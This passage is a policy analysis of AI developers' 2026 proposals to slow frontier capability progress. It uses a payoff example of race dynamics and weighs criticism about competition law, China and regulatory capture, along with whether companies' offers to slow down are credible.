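Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each value racing ahead alone at 4, slowing down together at 3, racing together at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races and 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although a rule binding both to slow down would have given them 3 each.

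A different developer might expect to win the race. It values racing together at 2 and slowing down together at 1, so a binding rule would make it worse off. It can still say that it would slow down if everyone else did, because it gives up nothing until somebody accepts. The offer alone is therefore weak evidence of which kind of developer is making it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The leaders of several other large AI companies soon joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). They included Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to Axios (*AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

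The proposals became more specific in November. Amodei suggested laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses these principles alongside a similar offer from OpenAI. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

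#### Why the companies do not simply agree

David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, bluntly answered Amodei's September essay: "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes this reply and reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also held the companies responsible for making AI safe. Johnson opposed a moratorium and warned about competition from China.

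Sacks has a point that the few companies that build the most capable models do not need a law to begin slowing down if their leaders all want to. But an agreement between rivals to delay their products could break competition law, and nothing would stop a company from leaving it. Saunders notes that Congress already had a bill to address the antitrust problem, while the House was preparing to vote on a different one about electricity costs.

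An American agreement would also leave out Chinese developers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks this is the main gap in Amodei's plan. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing its lead.

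Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. So even people who agree that companies cannot slow down alone disagree about who has to join them. If Lifland is right, binding every American company would only shift the same problem from companies to governments.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks made this accusation against the November plan, and Amodei had acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of it.

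Sacks had objected in more detail in October to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and he warned that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law. His concern is reasonable, because more small companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing power gets cheaper. But legislators could address it by raising the threshold or updating it regularly, and keep the rest of the bill.

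A slowdown might protect whichever company is ahead when it begins. But the developers of the strongest models would also bear most of the burden of resident evaluators and waiting periods, and a company that wanted only to keep out small rivals could have asked for something less intrusive. Amodei may well want to reduce the danger and also expect the rules to suit Anthropic. Even if he does, a binding rule could reduce the danger, provided that legislators, not Anthropic, set its terms.

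#### Offers that nobody has tested

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects any strict bill to face a president who prefers light regulation and can veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. While a strict law seems unlikely to pass, a company can support one with little risk of having to obey it.

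Anthropic has already adopted some of its proposals voluntarily, and its six-week delay in training its next model is an immediate sacrifice. These are better signals than an essay, though small ones so far. Lobbying will provide better evidence as bills move forward, because a company that wants shared limits should support them even when the details hurt its own plans. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have already urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their positions on legislation with their safety commitments. If a company offered to slow down under shared rules but fought those rules once they were likely to pass, fear of acting alone would no longer be a good explanation for its earlier retreats.
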